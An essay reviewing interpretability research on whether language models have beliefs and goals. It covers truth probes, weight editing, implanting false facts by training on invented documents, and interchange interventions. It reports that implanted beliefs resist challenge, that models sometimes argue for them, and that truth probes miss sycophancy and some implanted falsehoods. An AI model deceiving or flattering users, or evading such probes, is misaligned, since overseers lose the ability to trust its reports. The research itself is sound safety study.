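Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics, and trained probes to tell whether each answer was right. Probes for two general-knowledge datasets pointed in similar directions and worked on each other's questions. Most other pairs of probes had little in common, and probes trained on six datasets didn't work well on the seventh.

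But a probe for correct answers isn't quite a probe for beliefs. When a model confidently gives a wrong answer, a belief probe should report that the model accepts it, whereas Azizian and colleagues trained their probes to report an error. What makes answers wrong in biology may be unrelated to what makes them wrong in arithmetic, even if the model represents acceptance the same way in both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which used statements instead of the model's own answers, found better transfer. It reports that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

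These results need not conflict if a model has several truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specialised directions exist side by side, drawing on statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. It also reports that the later stages of training reorganise these directions, so probes for factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This failure seriously limits the use of truth probes as lie detectors.

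### One edit, many answers

A belief stored in the weights should affect every answer that depends on it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the activations for the tower's name until the model stopped answering "Paris", and then restored them piece by piece. Restoring activations in certain middle layers did the most to bring the answer back. When the researchers changed weights in those layers so that the model put the tower in Rome, its answers to reworded questions usually changed too, while most answers about other things did not.

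Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that this is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, which requires a common cause behind all the answers that depend on one fact. Davies doubted that networks could have it. He thought that all inputs about the same thing must share a property that triggers the common cause, but in a network the pattern for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models give words with similar meanings similar patterns, and that similarity is enough if the network processes those patterns in the same way. The results with reworded questions suggest that the network does process them in the same way.

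Budding notes that the edits didn't always generalise and sometimes affected unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other layers worked about as well, so the place where restoring activations helps most may not be where the model stores the fact.

Chalmers mentions that after the edit, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt beginning "Rome has a tower called". The common cause therefore seems to produce answers only to questions that start from the tower, whereas the proposition that the tower is in Rome also bears on questions that start from Rome. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge amounts to belief, and this result is a good reason to distinguish them. Evans thought a belief must be available for many different projects, and the edited information wasn't available for a question about Rome.

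### How deeply can a model believe a false fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested implanted facts much more severely. They chose 24 false claims, from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and usually implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive instructions asserting the claim and used the most effective one.
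- **Editing.** They changed selected weights directly, using a method called AlphaEdit.
- **Training on documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the claim for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

One false claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believed this should do more than repeat it, so the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Unlike directly edited models, prompted models and document-trained models usually gave answers that fitted the false claim, except when it was very implausible. This is a reason not to infer too much from Meng and colleagues' results, although Slocum and colleagues used a different editing method and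 more complicated claims.

The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that they had recently learned something false and should rely on common sense, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Document-trained models mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Giving a document-trained reasoning model more time to think made hardly any difference.

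Persistence is a questionable measure of belief, however. People normally give up a belief when they see a good enough reason, so a model that maintains a claim through every contradiction may be less like an ordinary believer than one that sometimes abandons it. In the gravity case, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a passage stating it.

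Prompting looked almost as successful as training on standard truth probes. Under both methods, the probes classified the false statement as true and the real fact as false for most kinds of claim. But the prompted models abandoned the same claims when challenged. Similarly, a person who supposes something for the sake of argument reasons from it but drops it when asked what she really thinks. The probes may have picked up whatever the model was treating as true in that conversation, without distinguishing belief from supposition, a difference that Chalmers wants a thought log to record.

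For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model and added 20 real facts that they did not implant. They included the true implants so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from invented documents. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims, but they missed all the false news set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five false events set before then.

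Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief. One of their probes relied partly on features connected with hypothetical situations, which might indicate supposition. But it also relied on how ordinary a text seemed, and the invented documents contained an unusually large number of words expressing surprise.

A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to combine the flexibility of a prompt with the effects of training. The researchers trained a model to continue documents in a way consistent with whatever facts its instructions stated. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the stated facts in longer arguments, unlike models with the fact trained into their weights. That fits Chalmers's distinction between attitudes in activations and attitudes in weights. However, the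 amount of training data may partly explain the difference, because the models with the fact in their weights trained on 10,000 documents about that single fact, while the model that took facts from its instructions trained on only 200 to 500 documents per fact.

### Why goals are harder

Chalmers observes that it isn't obvious how to extend probing to a model's goals without independent information about them. A researcher can label "Paris is in France" as true without knowing anything about the model, but she has no comparable labels for its goals. She could assign goals in the prompt and train a probe to tell them apart, but the probe might detect only the words used to assign them.

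Methods that don't need labels have a related problem. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that redescribes a model's activations using a few features from a very large set. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied one with 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active when the model was sycophantic. But as Chalmers says, someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. The feature might correspond to a goal of pleasing the user, or just to a habit visible in the text.

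A goal differs from other states in how it combines with beliefs. Researchers can therefore look for a state that combines with beliefs as the prediction rule describes, even without a list of the model's real goals.

### Copying a desire into another run

The method depends on a precise definition of when a simple description is true of a complicated network. We write down a high-level model with a few variables and a rule for how they interact, and pair each variable with a state of the network. The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a variable in the model and making the matching change to its paired state in the network always leads both to the same output.

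Suppose a language model plays a text game in which it should open a chest if it wants a key and believes the key is in the chest. The high-level model has three variables, each either 0 or 1, and one rule:

action = belief AND desire

In the first run, the model's input from the game states that the key is in the chest, but the model's task is to fetch a lamp. In the second run, its task is to fetch the key, but the key is on the table. The model leaves the chest closed in both runs. We then repeat the first run, replace the state paired with desire with the corresponding state from the second run, and let the rest of the network run as usual.

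| | Believes the key is in the chest | Wants the key | Opens the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | yes | no | no |
| Second run | no | yes | no |
| First run with the second run's desire | yes | yes | yes, if the rule holds |

If the model opens the chest, it can't have copied that decision from the second run, which didn't contain it. The new desire must have combined with the belief already there.

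Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, and they measure how often the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. Each run can have any of four combinations of belief and desire, so there are sixteen ordered pairs of runs, and the rule predicts an open chest in four of them. The output would still match in twelve of the sixteen if the copied state did nothing, if it carried over the whole decision from the second run, or if the model never opened the chest. A score of 75 per cent is therefore no evidence for a desire. The pair in the table is more informative than the average, because the rule predicts an open chest there and all three alternatives predict a closed one.

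We need one more control to rule out a state that only keeps the topic of keys active. In another run, we could tell the model to leave the key alone, then copy the state from that run. The key is just as prominent there, so if the copied state still made the model open the chest, the state would represent the topic of keys rather than the desire for one.

### Maps that fit anything

A desire probably isn't stored in a few dedicated units, so researchers look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They reserve some of these numbers for "desire", swap them between runs, and convert the list back into activations. They usually allow only linear maps, which choose new axes for the same space.

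Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that restriction and under fairly mild assumptions, some map makes any algorithm fit any network. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output has some pattern of activations that would produce it, and that the network gives the right answers on the task. Because different inputs produce different activations, the activations at each layer contain enough information to identify the whole input. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to compute what the belief and desire should be and write the results into the reserved numbers. After the swap, the reverse map can compute the new answer and produce activations that lead to it, so the fit may reflect computation done by the map rather than by the network.

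The experimental results went further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to finish with the recipient's name. They tested an algorithm that works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a complicated map, the algorithm fitted language models perfectly even when their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task. It also fitted small trained models that had never learned the task. Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, which had 410 million parameters, their fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

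Schaffner objected that a shared structure isn't enough for reduction, but the spring and the circuit do at least share one. With unrestricted maps, a perfect score doesn't establish even that, so the problem is closer to Newman's complaint that such matches come too easily. Interventions seemed to answer Schaffner, because they test whether a state affects the very system whose behaviour we want to explain. But they answer him only if the structure identified as a "desire" is in the network and isn't supplied by the researchers' map.

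The theorem doesn't apply if researchers use only linear maps, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but admit that they can't formally justify doing so. Researchers could also report how complex a map must be to reach a given score, as they once tried to do with probes. Running the same search on a random network helps too, because a fit that also appears there isn't evidence of what a trained network has learned.

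The most convincing check is to try the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues found a map using one set of names and tested it on different names, it fit poorly. A stricter test could draw on folk psychology, in which "wants the key" is supposed to help explain not only opening chests but also asking where the key is, buying it and being disappointed when it is lost. Researchers could find a map using the chests, freeze it, and then check whether the same state plays its part in the other cases. This would rule out a map that merely records which chests to open.

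### What a label tells a safety researcher

Suppose a safety researcher reads that someone has used a probe to find a "belief" direction in a model. She can infer that the model's activations differ between true and false statements of the kinds tested, at that layer and with that sort of prompt. This difference could help flag answers for review. She can't yet infer that the model relies on it, or that the probe would detect a lie on another subject.

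If changing an internal state of a language model changes the model's advice, plans and inferences in the expected ways, a researcher has grounds for predicting what the model will do in similar situations. To call the state a goal, the researcher also needs evidence that it leads to different actions when the model's beliefs differ. Even then, the model may not keep the goal in unfamiliar situations, and it may have other goals.

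The direction won't work in another model, because activations in the same position in two models have no particular connection. The versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in these studies both have 3,584 activations per token in each layer, so a probe for one would run on the other without an error, but its readings would be meaningless. Large models are somewhat similar in which items they represent close together, but a translation between them would need its own tests.

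The same caution applies to a single model over time. If later training reorganises truth directions, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports, a probe that worked before an update may fail after it. The procedure can carry over, and sometimes the general pattern of results can too. For example, Azizian and colleagues found similar failures of transfer in models from three developers, though they had to train new probes for each.

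Failing to find a goal is weak evidence that there is none. Most of these probes test for a linear representation at one position in the text and one layer at a time. A model could store a goal across several layers, or in a form that no linear probe can read.
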